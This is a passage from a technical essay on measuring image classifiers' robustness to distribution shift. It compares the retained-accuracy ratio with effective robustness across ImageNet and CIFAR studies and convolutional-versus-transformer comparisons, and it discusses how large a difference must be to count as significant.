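| 60 | 40.3 | 19.7 | 67.1 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 56.9 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 78.3 | 11.7 | 87.0 | 2.2 |
| 99 | 96.6 | 2.4 | 97.6 | 3.4 |

The two alternatives to the share also change along this line. As base accuracy rises, the absolute drop grows until base accuracy reaches about 60 percent and then shrinks, while the error factor gets steadily worse. The same results could therefore be used to argue that better classifiers are more robust, by citing the share, or less robust, by citing the error factor.

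### How well real models fit a line

Taori and colleagues looked for such trends among 204 ImageNet models. They fitted each line on the logit scale, using only the 78 "standard" models, which were trained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet without any technique meant to increase robustness. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 (the proportion of the variation between models that the line accounts for). The $r^2$ was 0.95 for ObjectNet and for single frames from one of the video sets, and 0.83 for frames from the other video set, whose categories match ImageNet's less well.

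AlexNet and PNASNet, the weakest and strongest networks in Recht and colleagues' comparison, retain 77.9 and 87.1 percent of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues fit a line that predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, and AlexNet falls 0.28 points below it while PNASNet falls 0.21 points above. Nearly all of the nine-point gap in retained share could therefore be predicted from the two base accuracies.

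In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the search for a linear fit to more than 3,000 trained models, plotting accuracies on probit axes. For ImageNetV2, they report an $R^2$ of 0.996 across 219 models. Many of their other experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the shifted set is CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of CIFAR-10, a line fits 1,060 models with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fall on the same line as neural networks. The $R^2$ is 0.990 for CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite photographs of the same regions in later years, with each model scored on its worst region.

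Changing a network's size, regularisation, training time or number of training images (from 1 to 80 percent of CIFAR-10) moved it along the line but not off it. Taori and colleagues had found the same for ImageNetV2 when they trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. A network can therefore retain a larger share after more training, or a smaller share after training on fewer images, while staying on the same line as other models.

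The share's dependence on base accuracy can mislead research on what makes models robust. Taori and colleagues discuss a study by Gu and colleagues, who took networks that had classified one video frame correctly and measured how often they were also right on nearby frames, which is a form of retained share. It correlated strongly with accuracy on pictures with altered colours, with coefficients near 0.95. More accurate networks tend to do better on both, so the correlation doesn't by itself show that robustness to colour changes carries over to video. When Taori and colleagues measured each result relative to its trend line, the correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5, although the two teams had also prepared their videos differently. One network trained on images with altered saturation lost 1 point on such images, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On video it lost 18 points and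 the ordinary network lost 19.

### A model that produces the line

It isn't obvious why such different classifiers should line up. Miller and colleagues derive a line in a much simpler setting, with two equally common classes, labelled $1$ and $-1$. Each "image" is a list of $d$ numbers from a Gaussian cloud with spread $\sigma$ in every direction, centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights $\theta$, adds them up and answers with the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

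$$\mathrm{acc}_B=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

The shift multiplies the spread by $\gamma$ and moves the centre from $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction. Putting the new values into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_B)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

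In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any weights chosen independently of it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the size of the last term is at most $\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/d}$, and this bound goes to zero as $d$ grows. When $d$ is large, all the classifiers therefore lie close to a probit line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, whatever their weights.

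With the values from the paper's simulation, $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 60 percent base accuracy retains 95.1 percent of it, and one with 90 percent retains 90.6 percent. The share falls here because guessing is right half the time, so a weak classifier has little accuracy above chance to lose. After subtracting chance accuracy from both terms, the shares are 70 and 79 percent, so the share again rises with base accuracy. With two classes, whether the share rises or falls can depend on whether the evaluator corrects for chance.

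The derivation also suggests two cases in which a line should fail. The first is a network trained on pictures from outside the target dataset, whose weights may depend on $\Delta$, which can put it above the line. The second is a shift that changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. *Accuracy on the Line* tests the second case by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The $R^2$ is 0.44 for Gaussian noise that varies equally in all directions and 0.93 for noise with the same pattern of variation as the images. Real photographs are far from Gaussian clouds, so the model is better as evidence that a line can arise from simple causes than as an explanation of any particular line.

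### Effective robustness

If base accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, the natural remedy is to subtract the prediction. Taori and colleagues' effective robustness does this. With $T$ for the trend line,

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_S(f)-T(\mathrm{acc}_B(f)).$$

It is zero for every model in the invented examples above, with shares from 50.9 to 97.6 percent on the probit line alone.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, report both the ratio and effective robustness for 39 models. They average accuracy over the five usual natural shifts and use Taori and colleagues' models to fit the line

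$$\mathrm{logit}(y)=0.76\,\mathrm{logit}(x)-1.49,$$

which has a correlation of 0.99. Along it, the share stays between about 35 and 37 percent for base accuracies from 25 to 50 percent, then climbs to 43 percent at 70, 49 percent at 80 and 60 percent at 90. The table applies the line to six of their models. In their accuracies, which they round to whole percentages, an error of half a point either way can move effective robustness by about a point.

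| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Retained share (%) | Trend line (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP training on ImageNet-Captions | 25 | 9 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 70 | 30 | 43 | 30 | 0 |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | 75 | 35 | 47 | 34 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 80 | 41 | 51 | 39 | 2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP training on CC12M, fine-tuned | 69 | 36 | 52 | 29 | 7 |
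| ResNet-50, CLIP training on CC12M, zero-shot | 36 | 27 | 75 | 13 | 14 |

(ImageNet-Captions pairs ImageNet photographs with their original captions, and CC12M is a set of 12 million captioned images from the web.)

The first four models retain between 36 and 51 percent of their accuracy, but all are within about two points of the trend line. The trend predicts most of the difference in share between the supervised ResNet-50 and the supervised ViT-B/16 from their base accuracies of 70 and 80 percent. The ViT-B/16 and the fine-tuned CC12M network retain almost the same share for different reasons. The ViT-B/16's share is mainly due to its high base accuracy, while the CC12M network is seven points more accurate on the shifted images than the trend predicts from its base accuracy.

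### When the less accurate model has the higher share

A table of raw results that Feuer and colleagues published in 2022 contains a reversal between two models. One is a ResNet-50 trained on CC12M, from OpenCLIP, a public project that reproduces CLIP's training. The other is a ResNet-34 with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet.

| | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | Supervised ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set (%) | 36.0 | 73.3 |
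| ImageNet-A (%) | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-R (%) | 44.6 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (%) | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| ImageNetV2 (%) | 30.4 | 60.9 |
| ObjectNet (%) | 22.6 | 32.6 |
| Average of the five shifted sets (%) | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| Retained share (%) | 71.5 | 42.3 |

The OpenCLIP network retains a far larger share of its accuracy, but the ResNet-34 gets more of the shifted images right and twice as many of the ordinary photographs. The ResNet-34 is therefore the better choice for a mixture of images like these.

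The trend line can't explain this gap in retained share, because it predicts the opposite order. On Crabbé and colleagues' line, a model with the OpenCLIP network's base accuracy would retain 35 percent, and one with the ResNet-34's would retain 45 percent. Effective robustness is about 13 points for the OpenCLIP network and −2 for the ResNet-34, so it ranks them in the same order as retained share does. Both measures reflect a real difference in how the two networks respond to shifts, but neither accounts for the OpenCLIP network's base accuracy of 36 percent.

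The ResNet-34's lead in shifted accuracy also depends on which test sets are averaged. It comes largely from ImageNetV2, the set most like ordinary ImageNet. Without ImageNetV2, the OpenCLIP network averages 24.6 percent and the ResNet-34 averages 23.5 percent.

Feuer and colleagues themselves "do not recommend its use for comparing models whose base accuracy differs substantially", and here one model's base accuracy is twice the other's.

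### What effective robustness depends on

Effective robustness corrects for base accuracy only as well as the fitted line predicts, and the choice of reference models can change that line. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to networks trained only on ImageNet, so an effective robustness of zero means "as robust as an ordinary ImageNet network of this accuracy". In photographs from wildlife cameras, where the shift is a change of camera, *Accuracy on the Line* finds that networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different trend from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs. A pretrained network could therefore be well above one line and exactly on the other. The dataset that defines base accuracy also matters. Crabbé and colleagues cite work in which CLIP's advantage disappears once the base also includes another training distribution.

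The transformation matters mostly at the edges. As a rough illustration, take a line through just two points, the ImageNetV2 results of AlexNet (56.5 and 44.0 percent) and PNASNet (82.9 and 72.2 percent), and draw it on three scales:

| Base accuracy (%) | Prediction, untransformed (%) | Prediction, probit (%) | Prediction, logit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 26.9 |
| 70 | 58.4 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
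| 95 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |

The choice of scale makes a difference of about one point between the two networks and almost five points beyond them. For example, the OpenCLIP ResNet-50 scores 30.4 percent on ImageNetV2, and its effective robustness would be 8.4 points without a transformation, 4.4 on the probit scale and 3.6 on the logit scale. A real fit is much better constrained because it uses many more models, including weak ones. But the probit and logit scales were chosen because they fit the available models well, which doesn't guarantee a good fit outside the range of those models.

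Extrapolation is hard to avoid at the top of the range, where new models tend to be. EfficientNet-L2 has the highest base accuracy in Taori and colleagues' collection, at 88.3 percent, but it isn't one of the standard models, so its predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 depends on a line fitted entirely to weaker networks. Feuer and colleagues found a related problem when they changed the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. They concluded that a logit line fitted to low-accuracy models can't be trusted at high accuracy unless the architecture, loss function, data and labelling method stay the same.

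A single line fits ImageNet-A poorly because the trend bends sharply at ResNet-50's base accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit a separate line on each side of the bend. Above it, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Near the bend, effective robustness and the retained share are both sensitive to small errors in base accuracy, and the share rises steeply from almost zero within a few points of base accuracy.

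A given number of points of effective robustness also closes a larger fraction of the gap between base and shifted accuracy for a strong model than for a weak one. On the probit line in the earlier table, closing half that gap would add 9.9 points at 60 percent base accuracy but only 1.2 at 99 percent. EfficientNet-L2's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 1.1 points, which closes about an eighth of the gap, since the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points at its base accuracy and the actual drop is 7.5. Its share is 91.5 percent, compared with 90.3 for a model on the line at the same base accuracy.

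Effective robustness can rise while accuracy on shifted images falls. On one of the video sets, adversarially trained networks have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s are on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ResNet-50s without the treatment. Adversarial training also lowered base accuracy, so the predicted shifted accuracy fell even further than the actual one. Conversely, fine-tuning the CC12M network in the table from Crabbé and colleagues halves its effective robustness, from 14 to 7 points, and cuts its share from 75 to 52 percent. But it also raises the network's accuracy on the shifted images from 27 to 36 percent. This is why Taori and colleagues say a useful treatment should raise shifted accuracy as well as effective robustness.

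### Where the points scatter or slope downward

All of this assumes that shifted accuracy rises with base accuracy. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned over 31,000 networks of nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets. Only some pairs showed a clear upward trend. In others, networks with nearly equal base accuracy had very different shifted accuracies, every network failed on the shifted images, or the two accuracies had no clear relationship.

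When networks have nearly equal base accuracies, differences in share come almost entirely from differences in shifted accuracy. When every network fails on the shifted data, shifted accuracy is roughly a constant $c$, so the share is roughly $c/x$, where $x$ is base accuracy. This is the case with a positive intercept and no slope, and networks with higher base accuracy retain a smaller share.

Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, shows how wide the spread can be. The task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital whose slides were not used in training. According to *Accuracy on the Line*, networks with 95 percent base accuracy score from about 50 to 95 percent on the new hospital's slides, so they retain 53 to 100 percent of their base accuracy. Averaging ten training runs of each model doesn't remove the spread. You can still calculate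 effective robustness from a line fitted to such points, but the line predicts accuracy on the new slides very poorly.

Although the patterns varied, Wenzel and colleagues found that base error was the best single predictor of shifted error among the measures they took on the original data. They therefore adjusted every other measure for base error before testing whether it was informative. After this adjustment, measures such as calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy) and error on corrupted images added little to the prediction, while accuracy on another, held-out shifted dataset added much more. The retained share needs the same adjustment, because a high share is informative about performance on a new shift only if it predicts that performance better than base accuracy alone.

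Wenzel and colleagues never saw a trend of out-of-distribution accuracy falling as base accuracy rose, and they concluded that raising base accuracy remained a good strategy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that they missed the trend because of how they selected models. Teney, Oh and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, more epochs meant slightly higher base accuracy and lower accuracy on the new hospital's slides. When they plotted only the models retrained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and left the vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

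The changes in base accuracy were small, and the slope became obvious only after Teney and colleagues added models from a training method that pushes 24 copies of the last layer to rely on different features. Few people would train a classifier that way, but the pattern also appeared to some extent with standard methods on four of five further datasets. One of these datasets contains bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird.

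Their explanation is that some clues help on ordinary images but hurt on shifted ones. If cows appear on grass in the training pictures and on beaches in the shifted ones, a network that relies more on grass will gain base accuracy and lose shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify another cause of a downward slope, the combination of noisy data and nuisance features (image properties that don't help identify the class). They prove that this combination can produce a large error on shifted data for a linear classifier.

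When shifted accuracy $y$ falls as base accuracy $x$ rises, the share falls even faster. With $y=1.3-0.6x$, a model at 90 percent base accuracy scores 76 percent on the shifted images and retains 84.4 percent, while a model at 95 percent scores 73 percent and retains 76.8 percent. The share therefore ranks the first model higher, which is correct for the shifted images, whereas effective robustness is zero for both because they lie on the line.

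Across standard models, accuracy on ImageNet's shifted test sets rises with accuracy on ImageNet itself. This trend doesn't predict how further training will affect a single model. For example, further training on ImageNet images lowered BASIC's accuracy on ImageNet-R.

### When the simpler ratio is adequate

The ratio needs no reference models, transformation or fitted line, so it is worth using when base accuracy can't explain the result. How close two models' base accuracies must be to rule out that explanation depends on how steeply the retained share rises along the trend. On Crabbé and colleagues' line, the share rises by about 0.7 points for each point of base accuracy between 75 and 80 percent, and by about 1.3 points between 85 and 90. A five-point difference in retained share between models at 80 and 81 percent is therefore far more than the trend would produce. The trend alone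 produces an eight-point difference if the models are at 75 and 85 percent.

Where the share rises with base accuracy along the trend, a model may have a higher share than another only because its base accuracy is higher. The trend can't explain a higher share in a model with lower base accuracy, and in that case the confound makes the gap between the models look smaller than it is. This is probably why Crabbé and colleagues drew similar conclusions from the ratio and from effective robustness. Their zero-shot CLIP models mostly have lower base accuracies than supervised networks with the same architecture, but retain a much larger share.

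The safest comparison is still between models with similar base accuracy. In Feuer and colleagues' 2022 results, a ResNet trained on a sample of ImageNet has 36.7 percent base accuracy, close to the OpenCLIP ResNet-50's 36.0. The ImageNet network averages 10.0 percent on the five shifted sets, retaining 27.3 percent of its base accuracy, while the OpenCLIP network averages 25.7 percent and retains 71.5. Based on the trend line, the small gap in base accuracy would account for less than one point of that difference.

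## Comparing architectures

OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 and the ResNet trained on a sample of ImageNet have similar architectures, so architecture can't explain the 44-point gap between their retained shares. A higher retained share is evidence that one architecture is more robust than another only if the other differences between the networks are controlled. Both networks must have learned from the same data with the same augmentation, number of epochs and other training settings. They should be similar in size and base accuracy, and the evaluator must test both on the same shifts with the same image preparation.

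A comparison of two architectures cannot always keep both the training recipe and the base accuracy the same. A recipe that suits one architecture may suit another badly, so two networks trained identically can end up with very different base accuracies. Tuning the recipe for each network can make the accuracies match, but then the networks are no longer trained the same way. The dispute over convolutional networks and vision transformers includes both same-recipe and matched-accuracy comparisons, which test different things.

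### The early case for transformers

Around 2021, several teams reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, often crediting self-attention. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) describes these conclusions as almost unanimous but mostly misleading.

Their complaints match the premises above. Morrison and colleagues compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K with convolutional networks trained from scratch on the 1,000-class ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues included only very simple convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues tried to equalise the training recipes for ResNet-50 and DeiT, a vision transformer, by cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its augmentation and regularisation. DeiT then performed far below its usual level, so the result is of limited use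 for choosing the best available network. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found convolutional networks ahead on natural shifts.

Pinto and colleagues also tested the explanation. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph so that either half was enough to identify the class, and fine-tuned networks of both kinds on these pairs. When they replaced the photographs at random, accuracy stayed near 100 percent for almost every network. When they replaced the digits instead, it fell to about 50 percent, the level of guessing between the two classes. ViT-L/16 differed slightly, at 95.7 and 52.8 percent. Both kinds of network had learned to use the digit and ignore the photograph, so self-attention evidently doesn't stop a network from relying on the easiest clue.

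### Thirteen networks under one protocol

The main comparison by Pinto and colleagues covers 13 public networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with its own training recipe. Besides ViT and ConvNeXt, it includes Swin, a transformer that applies self-attention within small windows, and BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. Each share below is the average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch divided by accuracy on the full validation set.

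| Network | Parameters (millions) | Base accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152×4 (convolutional) | 936 | 78.2 | 45.2 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86 | 78.0 | 37.9 | 48.6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 304 | 84.4 | 57.2 | 67.8 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 87 | 84.7 | 57.3 | 67.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 88 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
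| Swin-L (transformer) | 195 | 85.8 | 62.3 | 72.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 196 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 72.3 |

The best-matched pairs are the ConvNeXt and Swin networks of equal size. ConvNeXt-B has both higher shifted accuracy and a higher retained share than Swin-B. In the larger pair, ConvNeXt-L is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but Swin-L retains slightly more of its accuracy. The same is true on ImageNetV2 alone, where ConvNeXt-L classifies 76.77 percent of the images correctly and Swin-L 76.65 percent, a difference of 12 images in 10,000. ConvNeXt-L retains 89.0 percent and Swin-L 89.3 percent, because ConvNeXt-L's base accuracy is about half a point higher. These results could be used to call either architecture more robust, but they are weak evidence for either claim.

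BiT-R152×4, a convolutional network, has almost the same base accuracy as ViT-B/16 and retains nine points more, but it has 11 times as many parameters. The smallest BiT, with 25 million parameters, retains only 47.6 percent, so size could easily account for the larger model's lead. Matching parameter counts isn't always enough for a fair comparison, either. Pinto and colleagues point out that ViT-L/32 has about as many parameters as ViT-L/16 but does only a quarter of the computation, because it divides the image into larger patches. ViT-L/32 is less accurate and less robust than even ViT-B/16.

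### Different data, different preparation

The same paper shows the effect of unequal pretraining by also testing three networks trained without ImageNet-21K. With the image preparation recommended for each network, ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, retains 59.6 percent without the extra data and 69.9 percent with it, while Swin-B, a transformer, retains 56.1 and 67.9 percent. ConvNeXt-B leads by two to four points when both networks have the extra data or neither does. If only Swin-B had it, Swin-B would lead by eight points, and if only ConvNeXt-B had it, ConvNeXt-B would lead by 14.

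Image preparation can matter nearly as much. For the table above, Pinto and colleagues resized every image to 256 pixels and cropped the central 224. They then switched, without further training, to the settings that timm, a public library of image models, recommends for each network. BiT-R152×4's base accuracy rose from 78.2 to 84.5 percent, and its percent retained rose from 57.8 to 67.5. ViT-L/16 hardly changed, so its ten-point lead over BiT in percent retained shrank to 0.2 points. Most of BiT's gain in percent retained came from ImageNet-A, where its accuracy rose from 30.8 to 58.5 percent.

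It isn't obvious whether it is fairer to prepare images the same way for all networks or to match each network's training. Using one setting keeps the input the same, but it may put networks trained on differently prepared images at a disadvantage. Resolution raises a similar problem, since a version of ViT-L/16 fine-tuned on images 384 pixels wide retains 72.5 percent, almost five points more than the version for 224 pixels.

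### ConvNeXt and ViT at equal base accuracy

Vishniakov and colleagues controlled for base accuracy by matching ConvNeXt and ViT networks on ImageNet accuracy, though the training recipes still differed. The two supervised networks have equal base accuracy, so the percent of performance retained and accuracy on the shifted data must rank them the same way. The CLIP-trained networks differ by 0.7 points in base accuracy, so the two measures could disagree slightly.

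On natural shifts, the paper describes the two architectures as similar on average under both kinds of training. Its conclusion nevertheless lists robustness among the advantages of the supervised ConvNeXt. The clearest differences come from other tests. PUG-ImageNet contains photorealistic computer-generated pictures of ImageNet classes, with controlled changes in pose, size, texture and other factors. The remaining tests alter the validation images by enlarging them, moving the crop or changing the resolution from the usual 224 pixels. These are the retained shares, in percent:

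| Test | ConvNeXt-B, supervised | ViT-B, supervised | ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | ViT-B, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-ImageNet, average | 37.7 | 34.4 | 40.7 | 37.6 |
| Enlarged three times | 80.1 | 64.1 | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| Crop moved 100 pixels | 97.3 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Resolution of 112 pixels | 91.3 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 58.4 |
| Resolution of 640 pixels | 95.3 | 87.1 | 28.5 | 77.5 |

ConvNeXt retains more than ViT on every test when both are supervised, but with CLIP training the better architecture depends on the test. The CLIP-trained ConvNeXt retains 19 points more than the ViT at the lowest resolution and 49 points less at the highest, so an average over the five tests would depend mostly on how many high-resolution tests the evaluator included. Retention and shifted accuracy rank the architectures differently only on the moved crop, where the CLIP-trained ViT is 0.4 points more accurate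 but retains 0.4 points less.

Even the large gap at 640 pixels seems more likely to come from the individual networks or their training than from convolutional architecture. At that resolution, a supervised ConvNeXt-Tiny retains 25 percent, while the next size up, ConvNeXt-Small, retains 95 percent. Both are convolutional, were pretrained on the same data and have base accuracies within two points of each other.

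Size also affects the result on PUG-ImageNet. ConvNeXt has higher accuracy and a higher retained share in six of seven ConvNeXt and ViT pairs of various sizes. The exception is the largest supervised pair, in which the ViT, with 632 million parameters, retains 42.5 percent and the ConvNeXt, with 350 million, retains 40.9 percent.

### Controlled training and a survey of 650 models

Public networks are rarely trained the same way, so Feuer and colleagues trained their own for the 2023 paper on data budgets. They built JANuS, a dataset of images in 100 classes with both labels and captions, and used it to train a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S/16, which has 88 percent as many parameters as the ResNet-50. Accuracy under shift is the average over four natural shifts, limited to the same classes where possible. The table shows a selection of their results, with retained shares added. The networks in the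 last two rows were trained on standard ImageNet datasets instead of JANuS.

| Training data | ResNet-50 base / shifted (%) | ResNet-50 share (%) | ViT-S/16 base / shifted (%) | ViT-S/16 share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 images | 87.0 / 42.4 | 48.7 | 71.3 / 25.6 | 35.9 |
| About 1.2 million images | 90.8 / 65.5 | 72.1 | 82.3 / 46.4 | 56.4 |
| About 2.4 million images | 92.7 / 70.2 | 75.7 | 87.8 / 57.6 | 65.6 |
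| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 95.6 / 50.5 | 52.8 | 94.2 / 47.4 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 93.9 / 53.8 | 57.3 | 95.7 / 54.3 | 56.7 |

In the first three rows, the ResNet retains at least 10 points more than the ViT, but its base accuracy is also 5 to 16 points higher. The ViT has learned the task less well, and the retained share can't distinguish that from a weakness under shift. On ImageNet, where the base accuracies are close, the ResNet's lead falls to 2.5 points. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the ViT is half a point more accurate on the shifted images but retains 0.6 points less. The paper describes the pretrained ViT as more robust than the ResNet, but a half-point difference is weak support for that claim.

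In the same paper's survey of more than 650 public models, transformers make up 60 of the 100 models with the highest average shifted accuracy on the 1,000-class task, even though the survey includes fewer transformers (204) than convolutional networks (385). About 29 percent of the transformers reached the top 100, compared with 10 percent of the convolutional networks.

The two results are compatible because they concern different networks. The controlled runs used a small, standard ViT and at most a few million images, and transformers tend to need more data than that. The survey includes models trained on hundreds of millions of images, and the transformers' advantage was greatest among those. It also includes much larger models: only 86 have more than 100 million parameters, but they make up 54 of the top 100. Comparing the best models of each type also favors whichever type has received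 more recent work.

Feuer and colleagues attribute the survey result partly to newer transformers with changes to the attention mechanism or the pretraining method. They tested this on the smallest training set, where GC-ViT, one of the newer designs, reached 80.3 percent base accuracy and 39.5 percent shifted accuracy, compared with 71.3 and 25.6 percent for the standard ViT. GC-ViT also retained a slightly larger share of its accuracy than the ResNet did, 49.2 percent against 48.7, although the ResNet is more accurate on both the ordinary and the shifted images. Transformer designs can therefore differ more from each other than some of them differ from a ResNet.

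### Battle of the Backbones

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared public pretrained networks on tasks from classification to image retrieval. For classification under shift, it ranked a supervised ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21K first and a Swin transformer second. The rankings are based on standard deviations above or below the average network, but retained shares can be calculated from the raw accuracies. The table covers supervised networks and averages the same four natural shifts as before. The shares are approximate because some of the base accuracies come from timm's published results.

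| Network | Pretraining data | Base accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.4 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet | 79.2 | 36.8 | 46.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet | 83.9 | 51.1 | 60.9 |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-21K | 84.5 | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet-21K | 85.9 | 62.3 | 72.6 |

ConvNeXt-Base retains 14.4 points more than ViT-Base when both are pretrained on ImageNet, and 8.3 points more when both are pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Differences in base accuracy would account for only about 4 and 1.5 of those points, respectively, based on the trend line from Crabbé and colleagues, which covers a slightly different set of shifts. ConvNeXt-Base also has much higher accuracy on the shifted data.

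The result still doesn't show that convolution is more robust, because ResNet-50 is also convolutional and retains no more than the ViT. The two convolutional networks differ by almost 15 points, as much as ConvNeXt and the ViT do. ConvNeXt is larger and newer in design than ResNet-50, and any of its features, or its training recipe, could explain the gap.

The training recipe can make a large difference within a single architecture. The ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21K retains 64.3 percent here, while the ViT-B/16 that Pinto and colleagues tested, also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, retains 48.6 percent. Their base accuracies are 84.5 and 78.0 percent. The gap of almost 16 points in retention probably comes mostly from training, though differences in the tests may contribute. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that the makers of public networks tuned them to varying degrees, which rules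 out an exact comparison.

The smaller gap after pretraining on ImageNet-21K is consistent with the results across all the tasks, where a network's relative performance correlated more strongly with the amount of its pretraining data for vision transformers (0.72) than for convolutional networks (0.33). Transformers' performance also rose more consistently with parameter count. Goldblum and colleagues tested almost nothing larger than ConvNeXt-Base and warn that transformers could outperform convolutional networks at larger scales. A ranking of architectures therefore needs to be reported with the amount of pretraining data and the network size.

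### Students of one teacher

Most of the networks in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a newer family that is better for comparison because its members learned from a common source. The family consists of a self-supervised vision transformer with seven billion parameters and a set of smaller networks distilled from it. In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher. The teacher stays fixed during training, and several students can learn from it in parallel.

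The students include ConvNeXts as well as ViTs. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), which uses the ConvNeXt students to detect manipulated images, lists four of them, with 29 to 198 million parameters, and reports that the teacher was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images. The smallest ConvNeXt has as many parameters as the ViT-S+ student, and ConvNeXt-Base is close in size to ViT-B. An evaluator could train the same linear probe on each frozen student and compare these pairs on the same shifted sets. This would remove differences in teacher and pretraining data, and if the base accuracies were similar, the shares of performance retained would be easier to interpret.

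The comparison would still be uneven in one way, because the teacher is a transformer. A ConvNeXt student has to imitate a different kind of network, while a ViT student imitates a larger version of itself. If the ConvNeXt retained less, the reason could be poor imitation rather than a weakness of convolution. A second set of students with a convolutional teacher would help to separate the two explanations.

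### How large a difference must be

Sampling error in the test set and variation between training runs affect even a well-matched comparison. The starting weights and the order of the training images depend on a random seed, so the same recipe gives slightly different networks each time.

A comparison based on a single run can easily mislead. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) compares students of two teachers, DINOv2-L and its successor DINOv3-L, by macro recall, the proportion of each species' images that the classifier recognises, averaged over species. With one seed, the DINOv2-L students did slightly better. Over five seeds, the DINOv3-L students did slightly better, averaging 95.33 percent against 95.12, but with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.31 points respectively, the difference was too small to favour either teacher.

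For two networks with $k$ training runs each, a difference in retained share exceeds both kinds of chance, at the usual 95 percent level, if

$$|R_A-R_B|>1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{k}}.$$

Here SE is the sampling error of each share, from the formula for confidence intervals given earlier, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the share between training runs. More runs shrink the second part but not the first, because every run faces the same test images. For ConvNeXt-B in the tests by Pinto and colleagues, the sampling error of the four-set share is about 0.27 points. If both networks have this error, the smallest convincing differences are:

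| Standard deviation between runs (points of share) | One run each (points) | Five runs each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

These figures assume that the two networks' sampling errors are independent, so the true minimum is somewhat lower when both classify the same images. But with only five runs, the standard deviation is uncertain, which raises the minimum. Smaller test sets also raise it. With only ImageNetV2, sampling error alone makes the minimum about 1.4 points.

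The second row shows roughly what would happen if average shifted accuracy varied as much as the bird classifiers' recall did. That assumption may be optimistic, because the bird images weren't shifted, and accuracy under shift can vary far more between runs, as it did on the Camelyon17 tissue images.

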